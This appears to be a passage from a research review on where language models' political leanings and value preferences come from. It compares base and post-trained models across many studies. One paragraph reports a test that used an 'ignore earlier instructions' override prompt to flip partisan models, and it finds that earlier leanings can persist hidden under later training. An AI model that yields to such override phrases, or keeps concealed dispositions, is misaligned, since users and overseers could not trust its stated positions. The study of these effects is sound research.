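The tuned versions scored around −2.75 in 2022, close to strong Democrats. In 2024 they scored between −1.84 and −2.66, when strong Democrats averaged −2.53. The base models scored within about one point of Americans who identify with neither party, except that Llama's base model scored −1.73 in 2022, between weak and strong Democrats.

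The researchers conclude that post-training introduces or greatly amplifies the partisan pattern, and that the pattern does not come mainly from pretraining data. Falcon and Qwen fit this conclusion well. Subtracting their shifts from −2.75 gives 2022 base scores slightly to the right of zero, at roughly +0.15 and +0.65. Llama fits less well. Its 2022 base score was already more than 60% of the way from zero to the tuned version's score, and the study's design does not show whether this was due to ordinary web text or assistant-style text.

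### What the base models' stable answers mean

A fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, always chose whichever option came first, "Support" or "Oppose", and the researchers excluded it. The other three gave the same most frequent answer under both orders on more than 85% of the questions, an improvement over the many earlier base models that failed this reordering test.

The researchers also measured how far each model mixed liberal and conservative positions. They coded a conservative answer as +1 and a liberal one as −1, then took the variance of the answers. If a model gives the conservative answer to a share p of the questions, this variance is

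variance = 4p(1 − p)

The score is 0 for a model that always takes the same side and 1 for an even mix. The median voter scored 0.79, and strong partisans averaged 0.61. The counts in the table are calculated from the variances and percentages in the study's supplement. A few questions are excluded because a model gave no valid answer.

| Model | Conservative answers, base | Variance, base | Conservative answers, tuned | Variance, tuned |
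|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 17 of 41 | 0.97 | 9 of 42 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12 of 46 | 0.77 | 8 of 46 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21 of 45 | 1.00 | 9 of 46 | 0.63 |

The Llama base model's positions were about as mixed between liberal and conservative as the median voter's, and those of the other two base models were more mixed. All three tuned versions scored close to strong partisans. In what they call an exploratory analysis, the researchers suggest that tuning makes a model's positions more coherent as well as moving them left. But the variance they use to measure this depends only on the share of conservative answers, so it falls whenever a model goes from an even mix to mostly liberal answers. The lower variance is therefore largely the leftward shift measured a second time, and it does not show whether the answers fit together the way a person's do.

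Post-training did more than strengthen the base models' weak leanings. Strengthening alone could turn a 55% preference for "Support" into 99%, but it would leave the most frequent answers unchanged. Qwen's conservative answers fell from 21 to 9, so tuning reversed at least 12 answers for Qwen, and it reversed at least 4 for Llama.

It is less clear why the base models gave stable, politically mixed answers. They may hold a mix of liberal and conservative opinions, as many voters do, or they may tend to choose the word "Support" whatever the proposal. A model that supported every proposal would give the same answer under both orders, and it would look politically mixed because some proposals are liberal and others conservative. Of the eight example questions in the supplement, "yes" is the conservative answer to three (easier permits for concealed guns, a 50% cut in legal immigration, more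 money for border security) and, roughly speaking, the liberal answer to the other five, which include a ban on assault rifles. A model that answered "yes" to all eight would have a variance of 0.94, close to Falcon's.

The supplement gives the share of conservative answers but not the share of "Support" answers, so the test remains open. But the counts limit this explanation. A model that always answered "Support" would give the conservative answer only on questions that propose something conservative, and a model that always answered "Oppose" would give it on all the others. Llama's base model gave 12 conservative answers out of 46, and Qwen's gave 21 out of 45. The two counts would be nearly equal if both models had repeated the same word, and would add up to about 45 if they had repeated opposite words. At least one model must therefore have done more than repeat a word, though both could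 still have a strong habit of agreeing.

Such a tendency would also make the 85% figure less impressive. If a model answers "Support" half the time, its answers under two orders would match 50% of the time by chance, and 85% agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.70. If it answers "Support" 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.17.

Two percentages would settle the matter: how often the model supports liberal proposals and how often it supports conservative ones. Both would be 100% for a model that agrees with everything, while a consistent liberal would have 100% and 0%. The gap between the percentages reflects politics, and their average reflects readiness to agree.

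A third possible explanation, which fits how base models learn, is that they predict the more popular answer to each question. Such a model would also be stable across orders and politically mixed, since the American majority takes the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others. It would score near the political centre without holding any positions. Comparing each base model's answers with the majority's, question by question, would show how much of the pattern this explains.

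### Reversing and rewording the statements

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) used reversed statements to control for models' tendency to agree. They started with 89 political statements from the World Values Survey and the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of each statement and a version that took the opposite political side. For example, a statement in favour of a strong leader who can ignore parliament became one in favour of a leader who works with parliament.

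The researchers combined the three versions with ten ways of introducing the statement, such as "Please respond to the provided statement", and collected three answers to each combination from 11 models. Four of the models were base models from 2023: Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2. The models wrote free text in almost all conditions, and a classifier labeled it as agreement, disagreement, neutral or unrelated.

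For each political side, the bias is the share of answers that agree with that side's statements minus the share that disagree. The overall score is

total bias = (bias towards right statements − bias towards left statements) / 2

Total bias runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 30%, while it agrees with 40% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%. Its bias is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 towards the left and 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 towards the right, so its total bias is (−0.2 − 0.4)/2 = −0.3. A model that agrees with everything has a bias of 1 towards both sides and a total of 0.

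The base models all scored around zero, and the tuned versions scored clearly further left in all three families. This agrees with the election survey, and the base models here are older and predate much of the current practice of midtraining on synthetic text. But a score of zero is again ambiguous, since a model that always stays neutral or answers at random would also get it.

The results for individual introductions suggest that the base models' average hides large swings. The base version of Llama 2 7B came out moderately left-wing when asked to "Give your opinion on the provided statement", but strongly right-wing when asked to "Please respond to the provided statement". A respondent who switched sides after such a small change in wording would not have a stable opinion in the sense used here. The tuned models, including the chat version of Llama 2 7B, stayed on the left under every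 introduction.

Some of the swing could be noise. The base models often wrote text that did not respond to the statement, and the researchers kept only answers that the classifier sorted with at least 90% confidence, which removed about a third of the data. They report large statistical uncertainty for the base models and add that prompting may not be the best way to evaluate them. The safest conclusion is that these base models showed no leaning strong enough to persist when the introduction changed, but the experiment is too imprecise to show whether they had weaker ones.

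### Which stage of post-training moves the answers

A released assistant has been through several stages of post-training, so comparing it with its base model can't show which stage produced the shift. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran the stages themselves and tested the models along the way. They cite earlier work by Perez and colleagues on how models move towards their users' beliefs during preference tuning, and they wanted to know how much had already changed before that stage.

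The researchers started with four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. They measured the models' values with 550 questions on 11 topics. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each model wrote five answers per question, and GPT-4o judged how strongly each answer supported or opposed the topic, or whether it was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

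Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly, and the direction depended on the data. On immigration, fine-tuning Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers by 0.38 within the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support by 0.15. Neither dataset was built to teach opinions about immigration, but their answers on the topic differ in the same way. About 72% of the relevant WildChat answers are neutral, probably because they come from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, while 67% of Alpaca's are supportive.

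The same base model thus became more neutral or more supportive depending on which ordinary instruction dataset it was fine-tuned on. Any leaning it already had did not determine the outcome. The speed of the change is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning also teaches a base model to answer the question at all. Before it learns to do so, its off-topic answers would probably count as neutral.

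Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference tuning with two widely used datasets and three algorithms: PPO (proximal policy optimization, used in classic RLHF), DPO, and SimPO, a simplified variant of DPO. They describe the changes as minimal. The table shows how the share of supportive answers changed after tuning on UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
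| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

"Minimal" fits most of these numbers, but not SimPO's 0.27 on climate change, which is larger than the 0.15 that Alpaca produced on immigration. These datasets still had less effect than the most influential fine-tuning data.

The main reason seems to be the data. In the usual preference datasets, the better-rated and worse-rated answers tend to take the same position and differ in length or style, so training on them does little to change the model's position. To test this, the researchers made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a value and the other opposed it. Training on these pairs with DPO strongly raised the model's support for immigration when the preferred answers supported it, but moved the model only part of the way toward opposition when they opposed it. SimPO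 shifted the model less. PPO hardly moved it in either direction because PPO penalizes drifting from the starting model. A weaker penalty allowed more movement.

Liu and colleagues controlled the opinions in the training data more tightly. Their OpinionQA questions included 200 that divide Democrats and Republicans, and they wrote 25 paraphrases of each question they used for training. They then built 11 training sets, raising the share of one group's answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained models along five paths. One used only supervised fine-tuning, and the others followed it with DPO, GRPO (group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to the same question), or both in either order.

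The agreement score is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's majority answer, divided by the number on which it gives either group's majority answer. The researchers define amplification as a score further from 0.5 than the first group's share of the training examples. For example, if 70% of the examples are Democratic and the model's agreement score for Democrats is 0.9, it has amplified the imbalance by 0.2.

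All five paths amplified the imbalance on questions the training had covered. Counting only a model's most likely answer would produce some of this amplification, since a model that had learned a 70/30 split perfectly would still pick the majority answer every time. But Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored the full probabilities. The two paths that ended in GRPO amplified least. Having the models reason before they answered also reduced amplification, though they still learned to favour the more common side.

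Fine-tuning can therefore make an assistant consistently partisan even if the base model isn't, and a modest majority of examples favoring one side can be enough. Later preference tuning doesn't necessarily remove the partisanship. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned already partisan models again on a roughly balanced set, the models returned to agreeing equally with both groups. DPO on a balanced set left them about as partisan as before.

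The models also shifted, by a smaller amount, on questions that the training set had not covered. A model trained on Democratic answers to some questions gave more Democratic answers to others, presumably because it had learned in pretraining which opinions tend to go together. If so, a base model can encode what Democrats think on a range of issues before any training makes it answer like one. The two sets of questions may also overlap in subject, which would make the generalisation less remarkable.

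Two models with the same final leaning can differ in how firmly they keep it. One test used models that had been trained in two stages and ended up siding with Democrats. When the prompt told them to ignore earlier instructions and choose the Republican answer, models that had been neutral after the first stage switched sides on 39% of questions, while those that had sided with Democrats since the first stage switched on 14%. In another test, the researchers scaled down the change that the last stage had made to the model's weights. Models that had gone from Republican to Democratic then switched sides on 59% of questions, and models that had been Democratic throughout switched on 1%. Later training had hidden the earlier leaning without removing it. The earlier leaning in these experiments came from fine-tuning, but a leaning from pretraining might persist in the same way, and a survey of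 only the post-trained assistant would miss it.

### Where the range of answers narrows

Post-training changes how varied a model's answers are as well as which side they take. Karouzos and colleagues measured this variety across the released checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, which split into three lines after the base model. The Think line is trained to reason at length, the Instruct line is trained to answer directly, and the RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. For each prompt in 15 tasks, the researchers drew 16 answers and measured how far apart they were in meaning, using a model that turns sentences into vectors. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

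| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

In Olmo 3, fine-tuning reduced the diversity of answers the most, although in theory preference tuning should reduce it more, because it rewards single answers rather than a spread. The researchers point to the training data as the reason. The Think line learned from about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, so even a model that faithfully reproduced their spread of answers would have a narrow one. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model but drew on more sources, and it regained some of the lost diversity before preference tuning with DPO removed much of it again.

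The loss was especially large on PRISM, a set of questions about values and contested topics, where the Think model lost 78% of the base model's diversity. Because answers can differ in wording without differing in opinion, a second measure checked whether pairs of answers contradicted each other. On PRISM, the final Think model's answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed, while the Instruct model's did not. So the Instruct model seems to have settled on positions, while the Think model may express conflicting views in similar language. The researchers say they cannot tell whether those contradictions reflect several viewpoints or incoherence.

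The base model's varied answers are also open to doubt, since they could come from imitating many speakers or from producing incoherent text. On tasks with right answers, Karouzos and colleagues could separate real variety from error by looking only at the correct answers. On a coding benchmark, only 38% of the diversity lost in post-training was a loss of variety among correct answers, and the rest came from the model making fewer mistakes. Opinion questions have no correct answers to filter by, so some of the variety that post-training removes may never have reflected different opinions.

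A better test is whether a model can adapt its answers to a particular person. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B some examples of a person's answers, or of other data with no single right answer, and had them predict the next one. Across 76 comparisons, post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in 7. The post-trained models had an advantage, because the researchers tried three prompt formats on them and used the best result. On tests of general ability, by contrast, post-training lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons.

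One task used individual respondents to the World Values Survey, with up to 21 examples in the prompt. The last two columns give the average penalty for the respondent's real answer, on the same logarithmic scale as pretraining.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Penalty, base | Penalty, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 1.50 | 4.10 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 1.74 | 4.35 |
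| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 1.57 | 1.76 |

The tuned models picked the right answer almost as often as the base models, but their confidence changed. A penalty of 1.50 means a model typically gave the real answer a probability of 22%, and a penalty of 4.10 means less than 2%. When the tuned Gemma model was wrong about a person, it had usually been almost certain of its answer. Tuning raised Llama's penalty much less.

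These results seem to conflict with the Swiss questionnaire experiment, in which the post-trained model followed respondents far better than its base model did. But a tendency to repeat an earlier "yes" or "no" would do less harm in a survey with more varied answer options, and the models also differ in size. Whether a base model follows respondents better than its post-trained version depends on the task.

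Released pairs can't show whether one-sided training causes such a loss, because their developers trained for many things at once. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) isolated the effect of one-sided training by training GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism against collectivism. The paper uses "base" for the model that training started from. GPT-4.1 mini was already an assistant, so the experiment tests the effect of further one-sided training, not pretraining. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable actions, one for each side, and the researchers averaged the results over both orders of the actions.

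Early in the first pass through the data, the fine-tuned models were already choosing the trained side on nearly all new questions, including ones about work and family, topics the training had left out. With further training, they also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt told them to, mostly because they failed to recognise which of the two actions matched the requested view. Refusal explained little of the decline. A short round of training on recognition alone restored much of their ability to take the other side and left their default preference mostly intact.

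A model's default answers can therefore change separately from its ability to answer from other viewpoints. The tuned models scored close to "strong Democrat" on the election survey, but those scores measure only their defaults, not whether they could still answer convincingly as a Republican or whether tuning had begun to weaken that ability too.

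## Tracing answers back to the pretraining data

If a base model's answers come from the text it learned to predict, they should vary with the balance of views in that text. The model should tend to agree with statements in favor of a policy when most of the text supports it, and to disagree when most of the text opposes it. A habit of answering A or "yes" would produce this pattern only by chance. A match between answers and text is therefore evidence that the answers depend on the content of the questions, even if each answer is close to an even split, as base models' adjusted responses were.

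### Stances in the text and in the models

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for this match in Olmo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B, three models whose public training data does not overlap. They sampled up to 500,000 documents from each pretraining dataset and used two language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% leaned either way, and there were 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The classifiers missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

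Another model judged which documents supported or opposed each of eight policies. A dataset's stance on a policy is

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. In the sample from RefinedWeb, Falcon's pretraining data, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, so the stance is 622/1,056, or 0.59. The scale runs from −1 to 1.

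The researchers measured the models' stances on the same policies using 239 statements from voting-advice tools in seven European countries. These tools are online questionnaires that match voters to parties. For example, agreeing that childcare should be free for at least three days a week counts as support for a larger welfare state. Each statement came in six wordings: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. The researchers combined these wordings with 12 instructions to make 72 versions, then sampled 30 answers to each, or 2,160 per statement.

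This is a much more thorough test than asking each question once, but it may not fully cancel a model's tendency to agree, because four of the wordings point one way and only two point the other. If all versions count equally, a model that always agreed would score (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33, on every statement instead of 0.

The table shows how closely each model's stances on the eight policies followed those in its training data. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of stances, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line.

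| Model | Training data | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Pretraining | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Midtraining | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | Preference pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 base | Pretraining | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia base | Pretraining | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

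The Pythia result is not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to the model's many invalid answers. This is unfortunate because Pythia was trained on the Pile, a dataset from 2020, so it is the model least likely to have picked up its opinions from chatbot-written text.

The base models' stances were also weak. Pythia had no significant stance on four of the eight policies, and Falcon and the Olmo 3 base model each had none on two of them. Pythia leaned slightly towards restricting migration, although slightly more documents in its training data opposed restrictions than supported them.

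### How little eight policies can establish

With eight data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and even a high correlation is an imprecise estimate. The rise from 0.91 to 0.96 after fine-tuning could easily be due to chance.

A more serious problem is that the left generally supports four of the eight policies and opposes the other four. The table shows the stances of two pretraining datasets, calculated from the document counts in the paper, alongside a hypothetical model that leans left by the same small amount on every policy.

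| Policy | RefinedWeb | The Pile | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Liberal society | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Larger welfare state | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Law and order | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Restrictive financial policy | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.10 |
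| Liberal economic policy | −0.49 | −0.47 | −0.10 |

The invented model's stances correlate with RefinedWeb's at 0.91, slightly higher than Falcon's 0.88, but it leans no further on the environment, where the text is lopsided, than on migration, where the text is nearly balanced. Falcon's correlation is therefore good evidence that the model leans the same way as its training text overall, but not that it follows the balance of views on each policy. Scoring every policy so that a positive number means "left" would test this, because the invented model would then have the same score on all eight policies and lose its advantage.

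The datasets also resemble each other too closely for the correlation to identify a source. Correlations between pairs of them range from 0.93 to above 0.99, so a model that matches its own training data will match the others almost as well. Falcon may have learned its leanings from RefinedWeb, but a model trained on any large collection of English web text might have learned the same ones. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as associative rather than causal.

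### Supreme Court cases

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, made a similar comparison using 32 US Supreme Court cases from a public survey, including one on whether states may ban large religious gatherings during a pandemic. The researchers searched five pretraining datasets for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. Llama's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the researchers' own ratings on a set of 80 documents. They then asked eight models about each case 30 times, using six prompt templates.

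Two post-trained versions of OLMo 7B correlated with Dolma, their pretraining dataset, at 0.63 and 0.57. With 32 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the higher figure is roughly 0.36 to 0.80. These correlations are lower than those for the eight policies, but they are harder to explain by a general lean to the left. A model that always took the liberal side should have matched Democratic respondents, but neither OLMo model correlated significantly with them. Both matched Dolma significantly better than they matched any human group.

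The match still does not show that the model's answers come from its own training data in particular. GPT-4o also matched Dolma better than it matched people, but OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-4o was trained on. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly with any of the datasets examined.

A bigger limitation is that all eight models were post-trained. Xu and colleagues argue that post-training shifts opinions relatively little, citing *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023). But that study tested additional pretraining on partisan text, not the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant. Xu and colleagues' better argument is that they found no significant correlation between the models' answers and the post-training data. Even so, their results show only that some assistants' answers resemble pretraining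 text. They don't establish whether the base models would have given the same answers.

### Word preferences in two model families

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested base models without giving them answer options. Half of the 54 prompts asked for the best thing, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half asked for the worst. They ranked possible answers by the probability the model gave them, and compared two groups of words from a dictionary compiled by psychologists. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships.

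When the prompt asked for the best thing, the base version of Google's Gemma 2 2B ranked communion words, such as "love", higher than the base version of Llama 3.2 3B did, and Llama ranked agency words higher. The differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. A model that merely produced "love" more often in every context would have ranked it higher both times, so the difference between the models depends on the meaning of the question. The prompts listed no answer options, so option order and labels can't explain the difference either.

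The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the test treated 54 closely related prompts as independent observations. It also involved only one pair of base models, so the result is less general than readers might infer from the p-value.

The same difference appeared in ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, and measured 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. When two bell-shaped distributions are that far apart, a random value from the higher one exceeds a random value from the lower one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The preference is relative, since even the Llama models had more communion words than agency words, on average, among their ten highest-scoring words. The Llama group averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma group averaged 5 and none.

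To compare the post-trained versions of the two families directly, Christian and colleagues scored each word by

score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

where p is the word's probability in the Gemma model and q is its probability in the Llama model. The weighting keeps very rare words from dominating. A word that rises from 0.1 to 0.4 scores 0.25 × ln 4, or about 0.35, while one that rises from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million scores almost nothing, although its probability has grown 10,000 times. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally increased with model size.

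The researchers then trained their own reward models from post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early, then stayed roughly constant for the last two-thirds of training. In further runs, it took about 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap. A reward model built on Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma, still differed from the Llama one with 106,000 pairs, the most they tried.

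These training runs show that a reward model can keep tendencies from the model it starts with. They do not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the starting models had already been through post-training. The evidence for a link to pretraining is that the two base models differ in a similar way. Google and Meta have not released the text those models learned from, so outside researchers cannot check which documents caused the difference.

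### Direction and strength

The finding that Olmo 3 already leans left before post-training seems to contradict *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, which concluded that the partisan pattern does not come mainly from pretraining. Separating the direction of a stance from its strength removes much of the conflict. Direction is the side a model favours on average, and strength is how far its answers are from an even split.

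On Ceron and colleagues' scale, a model with a stance of 0.06 agrees 53% of the time and disagrees 47%, while a model with a stance of 0.80 agrees 90% of the time. Both lean toward agreement, but only the second would seem to have an opinion. A model's correlation with the training data doesn't reflect this difference, because multiplying all of the model's stances by ten leaves the correlation unchanged. Statistical significance doesn't measure the strength of a stance either, since with 2,160 independent answers, even a 53/47 split would differ significantly from an even one.

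A lean across many questions also does not imply a stable answer to any one of them. For example, suppose a base model's stances are normally distributed across statements, with an average of 0.06 towards the left and a standard deviation of 0.30. Its more frequent answer would then be the conservative one on about 42% of the statements, which is close to the 17 conservative answers out of 41 that the Falcon 3 base model gave in the election survey. Researchers could correctly report a slight left-wing lean if they averaged the model's stances, or a political mixture if they recorded its most frequent answers.

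The data used to post-train Olmo 3 also helps explain why assistants lean more strongly. It had a smaller share of political documents than the pretraining data, but they were more one-sided. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1 in the fine-tuning data and by 4.5 to 1 in the preference data. On five of the eight policies, the stance expressed in the fine-tuning data was significantly stronger than in the pretraining datasets combined.

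Post-training can change the content of a model's answers as well as their strength. It reversed some of Qwen's answers in the election survey, and Bhatia and colleagues moved one base model in different directions by fine-tuning it on different data. We cannot tell from Olmo 3 which stage ultimately determines the model's answers, because its pretraining and post-training data lean the same way. Post-training may have strengthened the base model's lean or replaced it with another in the same direction.

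### Changing the training text

Researchers can get closer to the cause by changing the training text and measuring how the answers change. Feng and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words. They continued pretraining each model on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news outlets or Reddit. They then used economic and social scales from −10 to 10 to score each resulting model's responses to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test.

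The models generally moved toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. In the largest shift, training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97, on the conservative side of the social scale, to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, RoBERTa moved 1.60 points on that scale after training on Reddit text and 0.64 after training on news. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push RoBERTa to the extremes.

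*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, but it measured how readily the model adopted its users' views rather than how it answered a survey. The model was more receptive to left-wing users, and remained so after further training on political text from Wikipedia. Training on matched text from Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia with more right-wing political content, reversed this pattern.

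Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, also tested whether such a shift survives post-training. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on one of three kinds of Chinese text: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or general web pages. They then fine-tuned each version on the same English instructions and compared its answers about China's leaders and institutions with those of a model given only the fine-tuning.

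After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but the scripted articles had the largest effect, and the difference remained after identical fine-tuning. Since the other news covered similar topics in the same language, this difference suggests that the articles' slant mattered as well as their subject.

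All three experiments show that additional text can change a model's political responses, but not where a base model's original lean came from. The added text also came at the end of pretraining, and Waight and colleagues point out that text seen then probably influences the model more than earlier text. They say that training many models from scratch on different mixtures of data would be ideal but is prohibitively expensive.

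Such an experiment could settle the question for survey answers by changing the balance of views on a single policy. One set of base models would train on text in which documents supporting tighter migration rules outnumber opposing ones by two to one, and another set would train on text with the reverse ratio. The amount of text on migration and on every other topic would stay the same, and the developers would exclude text written by AI assistants. Each set would need several models with different random starting points to show how much answers vary by chance.

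If pretraining text determines the answers, the two sets of models should answer migration questions differently, even when researchers reverse the statements and reorder the options. Their answers on unrelated policies should stay much the same, which would rule out a general shift to the left or right. Researchers could then give all the models identical post-training to see how much of the difference remains in the assistants.

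## Tests of whether a model's choices form a consistent ranking

A model can answer every question in a survey stably and still be inconsistent across questions. Political surveys are poorly suited to detecting this because holding both liberal and conservative positions, as the base models in the election survey did, is not a contradiction. Choices between pairs of outcomes can contradict each other outright. For example, someone who prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a coffee mug, and a coffee mug to a kayak has no consistent ranking of the three.

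### Cycles and fitted utilities

The simplest test of coherence is to draw three outcomes at random, many times, and count how often a model's choices form a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. The three pairwise comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

Counting cycles ignores how strongly a model prefers one outcome to another. A utility model uses that information too. It gives each outcome x a utility, a number that varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and it assumes that the outcome with the higher utility at that moment wins. In the Thurstonian version the variation follows a bell curve, so the probability of choosing x over y is

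P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. It is 0.50 at zero, 0.84 at 1 and 0.98 at 2.

In this invented example, a fall in global poverty has a mean utility of 1.0, receiving $500,000 has 0.4 and receiving a kayak has −0.8. Each variance is 0.5, so the denominator is 1. The last column shows a second model, whose choices form a cycle.

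| Comparison | Difference in means | Predicted probability | Cyclic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less poverty over $500,000 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| $500,000 over a kayak | 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Less poverty over a kayak | 1.8 | 0.96 | 0.27 |

The first two differences between means determine the third, so the utility model makes a prediction that could turn out wrong. No three means come close to reproducing the cyclic model's choices. The best fit gives all three outcomes the same mean and predicts a probability of 0.50 for every comparison. Researchers therefore fit the utilities to some pairs and check how often the fitted utilities predict the more frequent choice on the remaining pairs.

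### Utility Engineering

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They presented two outcomes as observations about the state of the world, asked the model which state it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They collected 20 answers per pair, ten in each order.

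The 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs. The researchers used 8,965 of them to estimate 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome. They focused on pairs whose order was still unclear from the fit so far, and then tested the final fit on randomly chosen pairs.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. The conference version of *Utility Engineering* adds a comparison with a simulated model that answers at random. The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of held-out choices for GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant, and 50.3% for the random model. Across models, this accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The researchers say that coherence emerges with scale, though they plotted it against MMLU scores rather than model size.

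These results don't isolate the effect of pretraining, because all 33 models the paper lists for most of its experiments are chat or instruction-tuned versions. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar rankings, and they suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. But developers also post-train their assistants towards similar behaviour, which could produce the same resemblance.

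### Letter preferences counted as indifference

To deal with position bias, Mazeika and colleagues average a model's answers over both orders of the options. A model that answers "A" both times gets a 50/50 split, which counts as indifference between the outcomes in the utility model. They argue that models have learned to repeat a letter to express indifference when the prompt forces a choice.

Their best example is GPT-4o's choice between a car and a sum of money. In both orders, it chose the car over $1,000 and the money when the sum was $10,000, but at $3,000 it answered "A" each time. The letter determined the answer only when the two options were about equally attractive, much as Ok and colleagues found on knowledge questions. That seems a fair reason to score the $3,000 case as a tie, but the pattern doesn't require a learned strategy, since a simple bias towards "A" would also affect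 mainly close cases. The researchers add that averaging over orders made the utilities fit better in a wide range of models, but removing a letter bias should improve the fit whether or not the bias expresses anything.

The base models that Liu and colleagues tested almost always chose the first option. Under this method, a model that always did so would appear indifferent between any two outcomes. Its average confidence (the share of answers that go to the favoured outcome) would be exactly 50%. Even the random model scored 58.7%, because 20 random choices rarely split evenly. A very low score from a base model could therefore mean that it has no ranking, or that its tendency to choose the first option hides one.

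### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

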